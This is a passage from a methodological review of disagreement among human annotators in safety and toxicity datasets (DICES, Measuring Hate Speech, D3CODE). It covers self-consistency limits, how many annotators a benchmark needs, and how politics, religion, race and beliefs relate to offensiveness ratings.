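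To compare two annotators, the researchers list the rules found in only one annotator's set. They tested this on two annotators simulated by GPT-4o. "Alice" was told to treat weapons as safe, and "Bob" was told to treat drugs as safe. The concepts found only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those found only in Bob's all concerned weapons.

The method was less accurate with annotators who had no such instructions. For five language models labeling two other safety datasets, the rule sets predicted 71 to 83 percent of the labels correctly and identified 47 to 78 percent of the texts that the models had labeled unsafe. People are probably harder to predict than models, and DICES has only 350 labels per person, so some rules will fit by chance. Suppose an annotator labels a random third of the conversations unsafe, and the list has 100 concepts, which form 4,950 pairs. If each pair appears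 in four conversations, about 60 pairs will appear only in conversations that this annotator labeled unsafe, and each will look like a perfect rule.

### Three departures from the expert labels

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted a rule set to the experts' gold labels and looked for rules that individual annotators had but the experts did not. They describe three patterns. Some annotators called a conversation unsafe when the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot's reply was safe. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The third pattern was treating a follow-up question about a harmful topic as unsafe, presumably because it invites the user to continue.

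The researchers class the first pattern as an operational failure because the instructions asked about the chatbot's reply. They class the other two as ambiguity because the policy doesn't specify whether a deflection or a friendly question is an adequate response. These readings are plausible, but the rules can't confirm them. Replies in DICES are often friendly and noncommittal, so an annotator who objects to friendliness toward a hostile user will also call many conversations with hostile users unsafe. In the conversation about the lynching tree, an annotator who judged only the user's words and one who judged the cheerful reply could both have answered "unsafe."

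A misreading of this kind could easily be mistaken for strictness. People wrote the DICES conversations to provoke the chatbot, so an annotator who rates the user's words will find something unsafe in a large share of them. A multilevel model would give that annotator a high baseline, as it would for someone with a low tolerance for harm. Oesterling and colleagues don't count how many annotators follow each pattern, so we can't tell from their analysis how much of the 28 percent of variance attributed to strictness comes from misreading.

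They also used all 123 people who rated the conversations, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for low-quality work. This matters most for the supposed operational failures, since someone who skims a conversation and reacts to a slur may appear to follow the same rules as someone who misunderstood the instructions. It also affects groups unequally, because six of the 29 Black annotators were among the 19, and six votes can easily change a group's majority. But keeping everyone avoids discarding sincere people with unusual views. Running the analysis with and without the 19 would show how much the results depend on them.

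### Rules for groups

Oesterling and colleagues next fitted a rule set to the majority label within each demographic group. The set for millennials included a rule that was missing for Generation X and older annotators. This rule combined false factual claims with a kind chatbot that changes the subject, and it applied to a conversation in which the user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot eventually asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. The set for college-educated annotators included a rule that applied to a conversation in which the chatbot seemed to recommend tea for a cough.

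To check that such rules capture real differences, the researchers define a "unique rule contribution." Among the conversations that group A called unsafe and group B called safe, it is the share to which at least one of A's unique rules applies and no rule shared by both groups does. If 12 of 20 such conversations meet this condition, the contribution is 0.6. The researchers report that unique rules consistently predict where groups diverge, although the values were low for White annotators, whose unique rules often just redescribed conversations that both groups called unsafe.

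However, the measure will be high whenever the rules fit well, whether or not the groups really differ. Suppose both rule sets reproduce their group's labels perfectly. If A called a conversation unsafe and B called it safe, at least one of A's rules applies to it and none of B's do, including the rules the groups share. Any rule that applies must therefore be unique to A, so the measure is 1. The same would be true of two groups formed at random. Researchers could shuffle the annotators' demographic profiles, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did, to see what values to expect by chance. They could also fit the rules to half of each group and test them on the other half.

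The Mount Everest example also raises a problem for the three categories. Oesterling and colleagues called it policy ambiguity when individual annotators objected to a change of subject, but value pluralism when millennials objected more often than older people. The objection is the same in both cases, and a clearer rule about changing the subject might also remove the difference between the age groups.

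### Reasons that fit no category

Annotators' own comments give more direct evidence of what they were judging. In *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues analyzed 5,372 comments on 1,000 AI-generated images. Each of the 637 annotators saw about 50 images with the prompts that produced them, and rated how harmful each image was and whether it was biased, sexual or violent.

The instructions told annotators to focus on the image, but many judged the prompt too. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." This resembles the misreading in DICES, and here the annotators' comments confirm it. Another 168 comments expressed confusion about what the image or prompt was supposed to be.

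Flaws in the images caused another kind of disagreement. One annotator dismissed a distorted face as harmless, while another saw one in a different image as a sign of pain. Red paint frightened people who thought it was blood. People who disagree about such an image may share the same standards of harm but see different things in it. Fear was the most common emotion in the comments, with 233 mentions, and images that annotators considered harmless prompted more mentions of fear than any category except violence. The form had no place for "frightening but not harmful," so annotators had to decide whether fright counted as harm.

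Annotators also gave separate ratings, from 0 to 4, for how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful others would find it. The averages differ by group:

| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| White annotators | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

The gap between Black and White annotators is 0.39 points on the first question and 0.19 on the second. The gap between women and men shrinks from 0.21 to 0.08. If a survey asks only whether an image is harmful, annotators have to choose which of the two questions to answer, so the size of a group difference may depend on how they read the question. Wang and colleagues write that annotators were more consistent about harm to themselves, but the agreement scores they report are lower for harm to self (0.57) than for harm to others (0.66). Higher agreement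 about harm to others would make sense if people have similar ideas of what the public finds harmful, as with the common beliefs in Social Chemistry 101.

These comments can't show how common each reason is, because annotators commented on only 17 percent of the images they rated, and a third of the annotators never commented.

Annotators can also review the reasons for answers afterward, as they did with the sentence-pair data that Chew and colleagues analyzed. *VariErr NLI* (2024) reports such a review for 500 pairs. After the four annotators rejected those of their own answers whose explanations they no longer accepted, an average of 1.50 different answers per pair remained. When the other annotators judged the explanations instead, 1.28 remained. By the annotators' own account, some but not all of the original variation was therefore error.

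### Asking the same person twice

Few researchers ask an annotator the same question twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with their own earlier answers. Most of these repeated the question within the same session, when people may remember what they said.

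In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had German speakers who were fluent in English label 96 texts as hateful or not, with half the texts in each language. The participants labeled the texts again two to eight weeks later, with half of them switched to the other language. The 22 people who passed all the attention checks gave the same answer 74.5 percent of the time. Switching languages didn't explain the changed answers, since consistency was slightly lower (72.3 percent) when the language stayed the same. Individual consistency ranged from 20 to 91.6 percent. The lowest figure is oddly low, since tossing a coin would produce a match about half the time.

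In *Consistency is Key*, 16 annotators repeated four tasks after two weeks. Each task had 50 items, which the researchers chose because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Overall, the annotators gave the same answer both times in 74.2 percent of cases.

A person's answers can also change on a finer scale. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that when two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, their new scores correlated with their own old ones at only 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.68.

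### The most that a stable trait can explain

A stable trait, such as a person's religion or strictness, is the same on both occasions, so it can't explain why the person's answer changed. This limits how well such traits can predict answers. Suppose every annotator leans one way on every text and gives that answer 85 percent of the time. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 percent, which is the rate in the hate speech study. Even predictions based on every lasting fact about the annotators, including their opinion of each text, would be right only 85 percent of the time. If people waver more on some texts than on others, the same 74.5 percent rate implies a lower limit.

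The limit on how much disagreement lasting differences between people can explain is tighter. If all annotators were interchangeable, two people would disagree as often as one person changes their own answer. Only disagreement above that rate requires a lasting difference between people. In the hate speech study, different people disagreed 35.8 percent of the time, and the same person changed answers 25.5 percent of the time. Changes in individual people's answers would therefore produce 71 percent of the disagreement, leaving 29 percent for strictness, group membership and all lasting personal opinions. Here is the same calculation for the other tasks.

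| Task | Same person, asked twice, disagrees | Two people disagree | Share that wavering would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 25.5% | 35.8% | 71% |
| Offensive language | 25.6% | 31.7% | 81% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 30.8% | 36.4% | 85% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 27.4% | 41.4% | 66% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 19.5% | 23.8% | 82% |

Lasting differences between people account for a larger share of the disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another than of the disagreement about offensive language. If stable moral outlooks were the main source of disagreement, one would expect the opposite. But the samples are small, and these shares could easily be off by several percentage points.

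Annotators don't always change one answer in four. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran cite an earlier project on abusive language in which closely supervised experts matched their own previous answers with a kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.49 in their own study. Online workers may be less attentive, and a few of the changes may be real changes of mind. Nobody has measured how often annotators change their answers in DICES, so the limit there could be higher or lower.

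Asking the same people again could also help explain disagreement on individual items. In the Scruples story about the unfaithful friend, we can't tell from the votes whether every reader was torn or readers split into two camps. If everyone was torn, many people would change their verdict when asked again, whereas members of two camps would mostly repeat theirs. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues propose that low agreement between people combined with high consistency within each person suggests different viewpoints, while low agreement and low consistency suggest ambiguity, difficulty or careless work. By this test, 18 percent of the offensive language items reflected different viewpoints and 30 percent reflected ambiguity or difficulty.

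However, the sorting failed its validation. Two researchers labeled each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their labels were not significantly related to the measured agreement and consistency. The problem may lie in the labels, since the two researchers barely agreed with each other (their kappa was 0.26 for offensive language and 0.02 for the task about reference). The measurements are also rough. With 16 annotators, an item's consistency has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is enough to move many items from one category to another.

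### How many annotators make a result repeatable

Adding annotators averages out some of this wavering. In the hate speech study, the majority label for a text was the same in both rounds 88.4 percent of the time, compared with 74.5 percent for individual answers. Several recent papers examine how many annotators per item a test of AI systems needs for another team to reproduce its results. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten are too few for many common ways of scoring. On a fixed budget, using fewer items and as many as 100 annotators per item could make results more repeatable.

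Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used a simulation to find the best split. For each simulated item, the program draws answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution fitted to a real dataset, much as in Lourie and colleagues' model of Scruples. It generates both the human answers and system A's answers from these probabilities, so system A imitates people perfectly. System B is made worse by mixing in random probabilities, which at one setting make up 30 percent of the mix, with the item's own making up the other 70 percent. The program scores both systems against the human answers and repeats the process 1,000 times. It also simulates a comparison of two equally good systems. A design is adequate if this second simulation would produce a difference as large as the one between A and B less than 5 percent of the time.

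On all five sets of labels, including those from DICES, at least one way of scoring needed no more than 1,000 answers in total, almost always with more than ten annotators per item. For example, 1,000 answers could come from 50 items with 20 annotators each. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five annotators are often too few. They add that more items help most when testing whether a system matches the majority answer, and more annotators when testing whether it reproduces the full range of answers.

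This simulation draws new annotators for every item, so it leaves out the effect a strict annotator has on every item their panel judges. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) address this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real answers. One version draws new annotators for each item, and the other keeps the same annotators across all the DICES conversations, or across each batch of comments in a large toxicity dataset. The table gives the smallest adequate budget among those tested and the number of annotators per item that worked best with it.

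| Dataset and what the test measures | New annotators for each item | Same annotators across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, full range of answers | 1,000 answers, 40 per item | 1,000 answers, 100 per item |
| DICES, majority answer | 5,000 answers, 40 per item | 5,000 answers, 40 per item |
| Toxicity, full range of answers | 500 answers, 9 per item | 1,000 answers, 20 per item |
| Toxicity, majority answer | 500 answers, 1 per item | 2,500 answers, 1 per item |

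These figures assume that 30 percent of system B's answers are random. When 20 percent were random, the test of the full range on DICES needed 2,500 answers with the same annotators throughout, and the test of the majority answer failed even with 50,000.

The figure of 100 annotators should be treated with caution because it was the highest number the researchers tried. With 1,000 answers in total, it also leaves only ten conversations, too few to cover the topics that a safety test should include. The low figures for toxicity may also be misleading. Each comment in that dataset had only about five annotators, so a simulated panel of 20 counts the same few people several times. When the researchers cut DICES to five annotators, the results were much like those for the toxicity data.

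These recommendations are all for telling a better AI system from a worse one. Pandita and colleagues leave comparisons between demographic groups to future work. Those comparisons probably require more people, because each group must be large enough to average out its members' differences in strictness and their inconsistent answers. Without the 19 removed annotators, the largest racial group in DICES-350 has 25 people.

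## Politics, religion and race in ratings of toxic language

Scruples and DICES don't record annotators' politics or religion, and Social Chemistry 101 has only the voting record of each annotator's state. In three studies of toxic language, which includes hateful, insulting and threatening writing, researchers asked annotators directly about their politics or religion. These studies are the best evidence that people with different outlooks label the same text differently. They also show that two groups can differ widely on one type of text, hardly at all on another, and in the opposite direction on a third.

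### Fifteen posts of three types

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 social media posts. Everyone rated every post, as in DICES-350. About 85 percent of the participants were white and 13 percent Black, and 59 percent were liberal and 29 percent conservative.

The researchers picked five posts of each type, taking care that no post belonged to two types:

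- Anti-Black posts express racial prejudice without slurs or swearing. One asks, "Where is white history month?" Another says the writer prefers not to have Black doctors.
- Posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, are about everyday matters such as sneakers and cutting off unhelpful friends.
- Vulgar posts contain swearwords but insult nobody. One complains that mosquito bites "fucking hurt."

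Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post was, then answered questions about seven attitudes. The questions about racist beliefs come from a 1986 questionnaire, which includes the statement that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States. The other questions measure belief that hate speech harms its targets, support for the freedom to say offensive things, attachment to tradition, insistence on correct English, empathy and altruism.

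For each type of post, Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings of the five posts and correlated these averages with the person's traits. A positive correlation below means that people with more of the trait tended to give higher ratings.

| Trait | Anti-Black posts: offensive | Anti-Black posts: racist | African American English: racist | Vulgar posts: offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
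| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | not significant |
| Hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | 0.53 | not significant | not significant |
| Freedom to offend | −0.39 | −0.47 | not significant | not significant |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | not significant | 0.25 |
| Correct English | −0.15 | −0.17 | not significant | 0.11 |

Conservatives gave lower ratings to the anti-Black posts and higher ratings to the vulgar posts. General leniency would have lowered their ratings of all three types of post. An average over all 15 posts would hide part of this group-by-item interaction.

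Sap and colleagues emphasize a different reversal. Conservatives and people with racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist than others did, but rated posts in African American English as more racist. The correlations do reverse sign, but they differ greatly in size. Politics accounts for 19 percent of the variance (the squared correlation) in how racist people found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1 percent for the dialect posts. No trait significantly predicted how offensive people found the dialect posts. Black and white annotators did not differ detectably on them either, which surprised the researchers.

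The large correlations for anti-Black posts use each person's average rating of five posts, and averaging removes much of a person's idiosyncratic reaction to each one. Racist beliefs account for 33 percent of the variance in these averages. If people's ratings of any two of the posts have a correlation of 0.4, racist beliefs would account for only about 17 percent of the variance in ratings of a single post. That would still be far more than most demographic effects in this field.

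### The reversal on 571 posts

Five posts of each type are a small sample, however many people rate them. Sap and colleagues therefore ran another study with 571 posts and 173 annotators. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post, so no group received harsher posts than another. To save time, the researchers asked annotators only one question about each attitude. They used a regression with an intercept for each annotator, whose coefficients are not on the same scale as the correlations above.

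| Trait | Anti-Black posts: offensive | Anti-Black posts: racist | African American English: offensive | African American English: racist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative politics | not significant | not significant | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.13 | −0.19 | 0.13 (borderline) | not significant |

The results for politics are almost the opposite of those in the 15-post study. Conservatives clearly rated the dialect posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the anti-Black posts. Neither study therefore finds a clear effect of politics on ratings of both types of post, though both find an effect of racist beliefs on ratings of anti-Black posts.

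Swearing may explain the stronger result for dialect in the 571-post set. The dialect posts in the 15-post study contained no vulgar words, but many of the 571 posts combine dialect with vulgar words, and conservatives also gave higher racism ratings to the vulgar posts in this set. The effect of politics was larger still (0.47) for dialect posts that contained a form of the n-word that Black speakers often use among themselves. Some annotators may treat any use of this word as racist, no matter who says it. The firmest evidence of a reversal is therefore the contrast between anti-Black posts and harmless swearing in the 15-post study, not the one between anti-Black posts and dialect.

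### Ratings of 107,620 comments

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) studied a much wider range of text in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They collected ratings from 17,280 people in the United States on 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan. Each comment received five ratings on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic." Each survey had 20 comments, so the number of ratings implies that many people took more than one survey.

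The researchers oversampled comments that people were likely to disagree about. They first scored a larger collection with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely readers are to find a text toxic. In a pilot study, people disagreed most about comments with middling to fairly high scores, so the researchers drew half of the final set from comments scoring between 0.5 and 0.8. All five annotators gave the same rating to only 15 percent of the comments, but a random sample from these sites would have produced more agreement.

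Kumar and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if the annotator rated it at least "moderately toxic." They used a regression to estimate how each trait changes the odds of such a rating with the other traits held constant. The last column below converts the odds into percentages, assuming that the comparison group calls 25 percent of comments toxic.

| Trait | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Comments called toxic |
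|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 38% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 35% |
| Has been a target of similar comments | Has not | 1.48 | 33% |
| Advanced degree | High school | 1.37 | 31% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 31% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 27% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 | 25% |
| Independent | Liberal | 0.90 | 23% |
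| Has seen similar comments before | Has not | 0.78 | 21% |

Conservatives and liberals give almost identical ratings on average. The large sample makes this estimate precise, and the reported standard error puts the odds ratio between about 0.99 and 1.06. This is consistent with the results for the 15 posts, because if conservatives are more lenient about some comments and stricter about others, the differences can cancel out over a mixed collection. The regression also holds the importance of religion constant, so if conservatives are more often religious, part of the total difference between conservatives and liberals appears in the table as an effect of religion.

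Religion has the largest effect, and the estimate is about 30 times its standard error. When very religious people called a comment toxic, they were more likely than nonreligious people to give each available reason, with odds ratios of 1.88 for threats, 1.60 for profanity, 1.45 for insults and 1.31 for attacks on someone's identity. This looks more like general strictness than a reaction to one type of comment, though a dislike of swearing may explain part of the effect, since participants cited profanity as a reason for about half of the toxic comments. Participants reported how important religion was to them but not which religion they followed, so the data can't show whether groups such as Christians and Muslims differ.

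The estimates for LGBTQ+ people and for targets of harassment are less secure. Someone who clicks at random will call 60 percent of comments at least moderately toxic, report having been a target half of the time, and choose "homosexual" or "bisexual" from the five options 40 percent of the time. In the whole sample, 29 percent of participants said they had been a target and 16 percent were LGBTQ+, so even a modest number of careless participants would exaggerate both effects. To screen for attention, the survey asked people to recall the word "toxic" and define it, which would catch some careless participants. Random clicking is less likely to explain the effect of religion, because 31 percent of participants called it very important, close to what random answers would give.

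Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have been harassed rate comments more strictly because they feel more empathy for other targets. But participants rated the comments first and then reported whether they had been the target of similar ones. Stricter raters may also count more of their own past encounters as harassment, which would produce the same association.

Kumar and colleagues also compared groups with individuals by looking for the Perspective score that best separated comments people wanted to see from those they didn't. A single cutoff for everyone was right 37 percent of the time, cutoffs for demographic groups at most 44 percent, and a personal cutoff for each participant 68 percent. The comparison is misleading as evidence that individual preferences matter far more than groups, because the researchers chose the cutoffs to maximize the F1 score, and the single cutoff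 flagged nearly every comment. Judging from the reported accuracy and precision, giving the same answer for every comment could have been right about 66 percent of the time. The personal cutoffs are barely better than that, and the researchers don't mention testing them on comments that had not been used to choose them.

### Comments and annotators on one scale

Kumar and colleagues estimate a group's average strictness over all comments. Researchers can use the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to test whether strictness depends on whom a comment attacks. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes how 11,143 annotators in the United States labeled the corpus's 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

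Annotators first marked which groups a comment was about. They then answered ten questions, such as whether it was disrespectful, whether it was insulting, whether it compared the group to animals and whether it called for killing its members. Kennedy and colleagues combined the answers into one score for each comment, running from support for a group, through neutral remarks and insults, to calls for genocide.

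They did this with item response theory, a set of methods that estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Their version is the many-facet Rasch model that Niu and colleagues applied to DICES, with an extra term because each annotator answers several questions about the same comment:

> log-odds of a higher answer = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty + annotator's strictness − difficulty of that answer

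(The original equation subtracts the annotator's term, so a high value there means a lenient annotator.)

Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1, the question about insults has a difficulty of 0, and the question about genocide has a difficulty of 3. Ignoring the last term, an average annotator's odds of giving the higher answer are 2.7 to 1 for insults and about 1 to 7 for genocide. An annotator with a strictness of 1 has odds 2.7 times as large on both questions. Comments, questions and annotators are all measured on the same scale.

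Each annotator judged 26 of the 50,070 comments. Six came from a small reference set that many annotators shared, and the other 20 overlapped with other annotators' batches. *Rating the Raters* (2026) counts 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 annotations. Because of these shared comments, the model can compare two annotators who never saw the same comment.

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94 percent for their estimates of annotators' strictness, which means that nearly all the variation in the estimates reflects real differences rather than estimation error. This figure is probably too high, because the model treats a person's ten answers about a comment as independent after accounting for the comment, the question and the person's general strictness. Someone who takes a joke literally may give high answers to most of the ten questions because of that one misunderstanding.

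The researchers also removed annotators whose answers fitted the model badly. Like the vetting in Scruples and DICES, this may exclude sincere people, such as someone who is lenient about most comments but very strict about those attacking one group. An analyst of group differences would want to find this kind of interaction between annotator and comment.

### Comments that target the annotator's own race

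In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used this corpus to test whether annotators react differently to comments about their own race. They fitted the model separately to 19,686 annotations of comments targeting Black people and to 7,333 annotations of comments targeting white people. This gave two estimates of strictness for each of the 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds of comment. The difference between the two estimates is the annotator's "lean."

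The median lean for Black annotators was 0.35, meaning that their odds of giving a higher answer were 1.42 times as large when a comment targeted Black people as when it targeted white people, after controlling for the comment's hatefulness. For white annotators, the odds were 0.97 times as large, which is almost no lean. The difference between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00013). One sentence in the paper describes annotators as more lenient toward comments about their own group, which is the reverse of the paper's results and conclusions.

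Traits other than race were also associated with lean. Relative to comments targeting white people, liberals were stricter about comments targeting Black people than conservatives were. The same was true of nonreligious people compared with Christians, women compared with men, and queer annotators compared with straight ones. Income and education made no clear difference. The largest difference was between Black and white annotators, but the result for politics had by far the smallest p-value. The sample probably contained many more conservatives than Black annotators, which would make a smaller difference easier to detect.

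Sachdeva and colleagues extended the analysis to eight racial categories, with a term for every combination of the annotator's race and the targeted race. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were significantly stricter about comments targeting their own group, but Latinx annotators were not, even though the sample included many of them. Most terms for annotators rating comments about other races were small and not significant.

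The model that controls for hatefulness has no independent measure of how hateful a comment is. It estimates hatefulness from the annotators' own answers, so the term means the judgment of the whole pool after correcting for individual strictness. If everyone in the pool took anti-Black comments too lightly, the model would give those comments lower scores. The analysis can therefore show that Black annotators are stricter about these comments than white annotators are, but not which group is closer to a correct standard.

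The results also depend on how annotators identified the target. They agreed fairly well, though far from perfectly, about which comments targeted a race (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67). Eight of the ten questions refer to the groups the annotator had marked. If one person thinks a comment attacks Black people and another thinks it attacks women, their answers to those eight questions are about different groups. Some of the apparent difference in strictness may therefore come from annotators interpreting the comments differently.

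Individual annotators varied much more than the group medians did. Both Black and white annotators included people who leaned strongly in each direction. These leans are rough estimates because the average annotator rated only about six of these comments. When Sachdeva and colleagues tested each person's lean separately, most were not significantly different from zero. Annotators of the same race agreed only slightly more than annotators overall. Averaged over the nine questions for which the paper reports it, alpha is 0.49 among Black annotators, 0.49 among white annotators and 0.45 among all annotators.

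On two of the reference comments, groups of annotators disagreed about some qualities and agreed about others. One comment was a crude insult to a Black woman. Black annotators rated it as more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than white annotators did, and as closer to hate speech, but the two groups agreed about how violent it was. The other was a claim that women don't need to be funny because men will sleep with them anyway. Women found it more insulting and humiliating than men did, but both generally agreed that it was not hate speech. A survey that asked only whether this comment was hate speech would not have shown the difference between men and women.

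### Beliefs compared with demographic categories

In the 15-post study, beliefs predicted ratings much better than demographic categories did. Racist beliefs account for 26 percent of the variance in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts, and belief in the harm of hate speech accounts for 20 percent. Politics accounts for 14 percent, gender for between 2 and 3 percent, and race for about 1 percent. The figure for race is small partly because only 13 percent of participants were Black, but with equal numbers of Black and white participants it would still be only about 2 percent. (These shares overlap, so they can't be added together.)

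Politics seems to matter here mainly because conservatism is correlated with scores on the racist beliefs scale (0.70). When those scores are held constant, conservatism has almost no correlation with racism ratings of the anti-Black posts (about −0.06, calculated from the published correlations). Racist beliefs still have a correlation of about −0.41 with the ratings when politics is held constant, by the same calculation. A project that wants to represent different views of racist language would learn more from a short questionnaire about these beliefs than from party labels.

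Part of this advantage comes from the similarity between the questionnaire and the task. One of the anti-Black posts says that racism against Black people isn't a big deal, and one of the statements on the racist beliefs scale is that discrimination is no longer a problem. Anyone who agrees with the statement is unlikely to be offended by the post, so the correlation partly measures whether people give consistent answers to nearly the same question. Participants also rated the posts before they filled in the questionnaire, which may have influenced their answers to it.

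More general beliefs are weaker predictors. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, the odds of calling a comment toxic were only 1.13 times as high for people who thought toxic comments were very frequently a problem as for people who thought they were not a problem. When Maurer and colleagues reanalyzed these data with baselines for comments and annotators, the only traits with a clear effect in all three subsets were opinions about the particular comment, such as whether a site should remove it, and those opinions are nearly the same as the toxicity rating.

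Single demographic categories also explain little of the disagreement in other datasets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* that no category accounts for more than 6.2 percent of the variation in answers to the same item in DICES, D3CODE or POPQUORN.

The results for racist beliefs are good evidence for the perspectivist claim that disagreement reflects real viewpoints. They also make it harder to accept keeping every viewpoint, because one of the viewpoints is that racist posts are harmless. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the term "annotator bias" because they see no single true label, but they do not want to preserve all such differences. They propose training members of the majority group, where needed, to be as sensitive as the minority annotators. That would mean choosing a standard, and the differences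 between annotators don't show which one to choose.

### How the choice of posts changes the result

Sap and colleagues chose their 15 posts to isolate features they expected to divide people. This is a sensible way to find a group difference, but it can greatly exaggerate how much groups differ in general. Suppose liberals and conservatives differ by one point on a tenth of comments and agree on the rest. A random sample would show an average difference of 0.1 points, while a study of only the divisive comments would show a difference of one point. Selecting posts of one type also prevents differences in opposite directions from canceling out. The 15-post study therefore can't show how much of the disagreement in an ordinary toxicity dataset comes from politics.

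The weaker results for the 571 posts are consistent with this, although the shorter questionnaire and smaller number of annotators could also have weakened them. The near-zero average effect of politics in the 107,620 comments is also consistent with it. More than half of those comments had a median rating of "not at all toxic," so political differences over the remark about white history month would have little influence on the average.

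In reply, one can argue that the average comment matters less than the comments where mistakes do the most harm. Mislabeling a complaint about mosquito bites does little harm. But Sap and colleagues point out that hateful posts often target racial minorities and can encourage violence against them, and that wrongly flagging African American English harms the people who speak it. On such posts, the choice of annotators can decide the label. Suppose 80 percent of liberals and 50 percent of conservatives would call a certain post racist. A panel of three liberals would label it racist by majority vote about 90 percent of the time, but a panel of three conservatives would do so only half of the time.

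Some evidence suggests that such differences carry over into automatic moderation. Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with people's racism ratings. The correlation was 0.29 for annotators with high scores for racist beliefs and 0.17 for those with low scores. They take this to mean that the tool underestimates anti-Black content much as annotators with high scores do. The difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056) and may have another explanation. If annotators with low scores called nearly all the posts very racist, their ratings would vary little, and no tool's scores could correlate strongly with them.

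A dataset can support both close study of hateful comments and estimates of how much groups differ overall if its builders know how likely each comment was to be selected. Kennedy and colleagues deliberately included many comments that seemed either hateful or supportive, but gave every comment in their collection some chance of selection. An analyst can therefore estimate the overall differences by weighting each comment to restore its share of the original collection. Sachdeva and colleagues report no such weighted estimate.

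## Countries, moral values and images: D3CODE and DIVE

Most of the annotators described so far lived in the United States. For D3CODE, people in 21 countries rated offensive comments, and for DIVE, people in the United States and Britain rated AI-generated images. The DIVE researchers recruited similar numbers of people from each of 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity.

### The same comments in eight regions

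For D3CODE, described in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries through a single online platform. They grouped the countries into eight regions of 516 to 554 people each. Latin America, for example, consists of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, and the "Sinosphere" consists of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. All the comments were in English, and all participants reported reading and writing it well.

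The 4,554 comments come from two public collections that earlier annotators had scored for toxicity. The researchers drew half of them at random from comments likely to cause disagreement, most of which had toxicity scores near the middle of the range. Another 40 percent mention groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10 percent express moral sentiments.

Each person rated 35 of these comments on a five-point scale, plus five plainly harmless ones as an attention check. At least three people from every region rated each full set of 35. D3CODE is therefore a collection of small crossed designs, each with about 33 people.

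Average ratings were highest in the Arab region (1.19 on a scale from 0 to 4) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The exceptions were Western Europe and North America; sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian region; and Oceania and the Sinosphere. The overall regional differences remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender or self-rated social status.

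These differences are probably less certain than the tests suggest. Everyone in a country belongs to the same region, so a comparison of regions is based on only 21 countries. The reported test has 7,515 degrees of freedom, which means its estimate of chance variation assumes roughly that many independent observations, more than there were annotators. Maurer and colleagues later examined the separate question of whether the results would hold with other annotators, by comparing demographically similar halves of D3CODE's pool.

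Countries within a region can also differ widely. China's average was below 0.6, so the other three Sinosphere countries must together have averaged about 0.9 or more, above Oceania's average. Davani and colleagues suggest that the low Chinese ratings may reflect local norms or an unusual pool of annotators, since two thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50, a much larger share than in most other countries.

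Davani and colleagues leave open which of the three kinds of comment divided people most. When they controlled for the kind of comment, the regional differences barely changed. But this control only accounts for some kinds being more offensive than others in every region. It doesn't test whether regions differ more about comments on religion or gender than about other comments.

### Most of the variation is within countries

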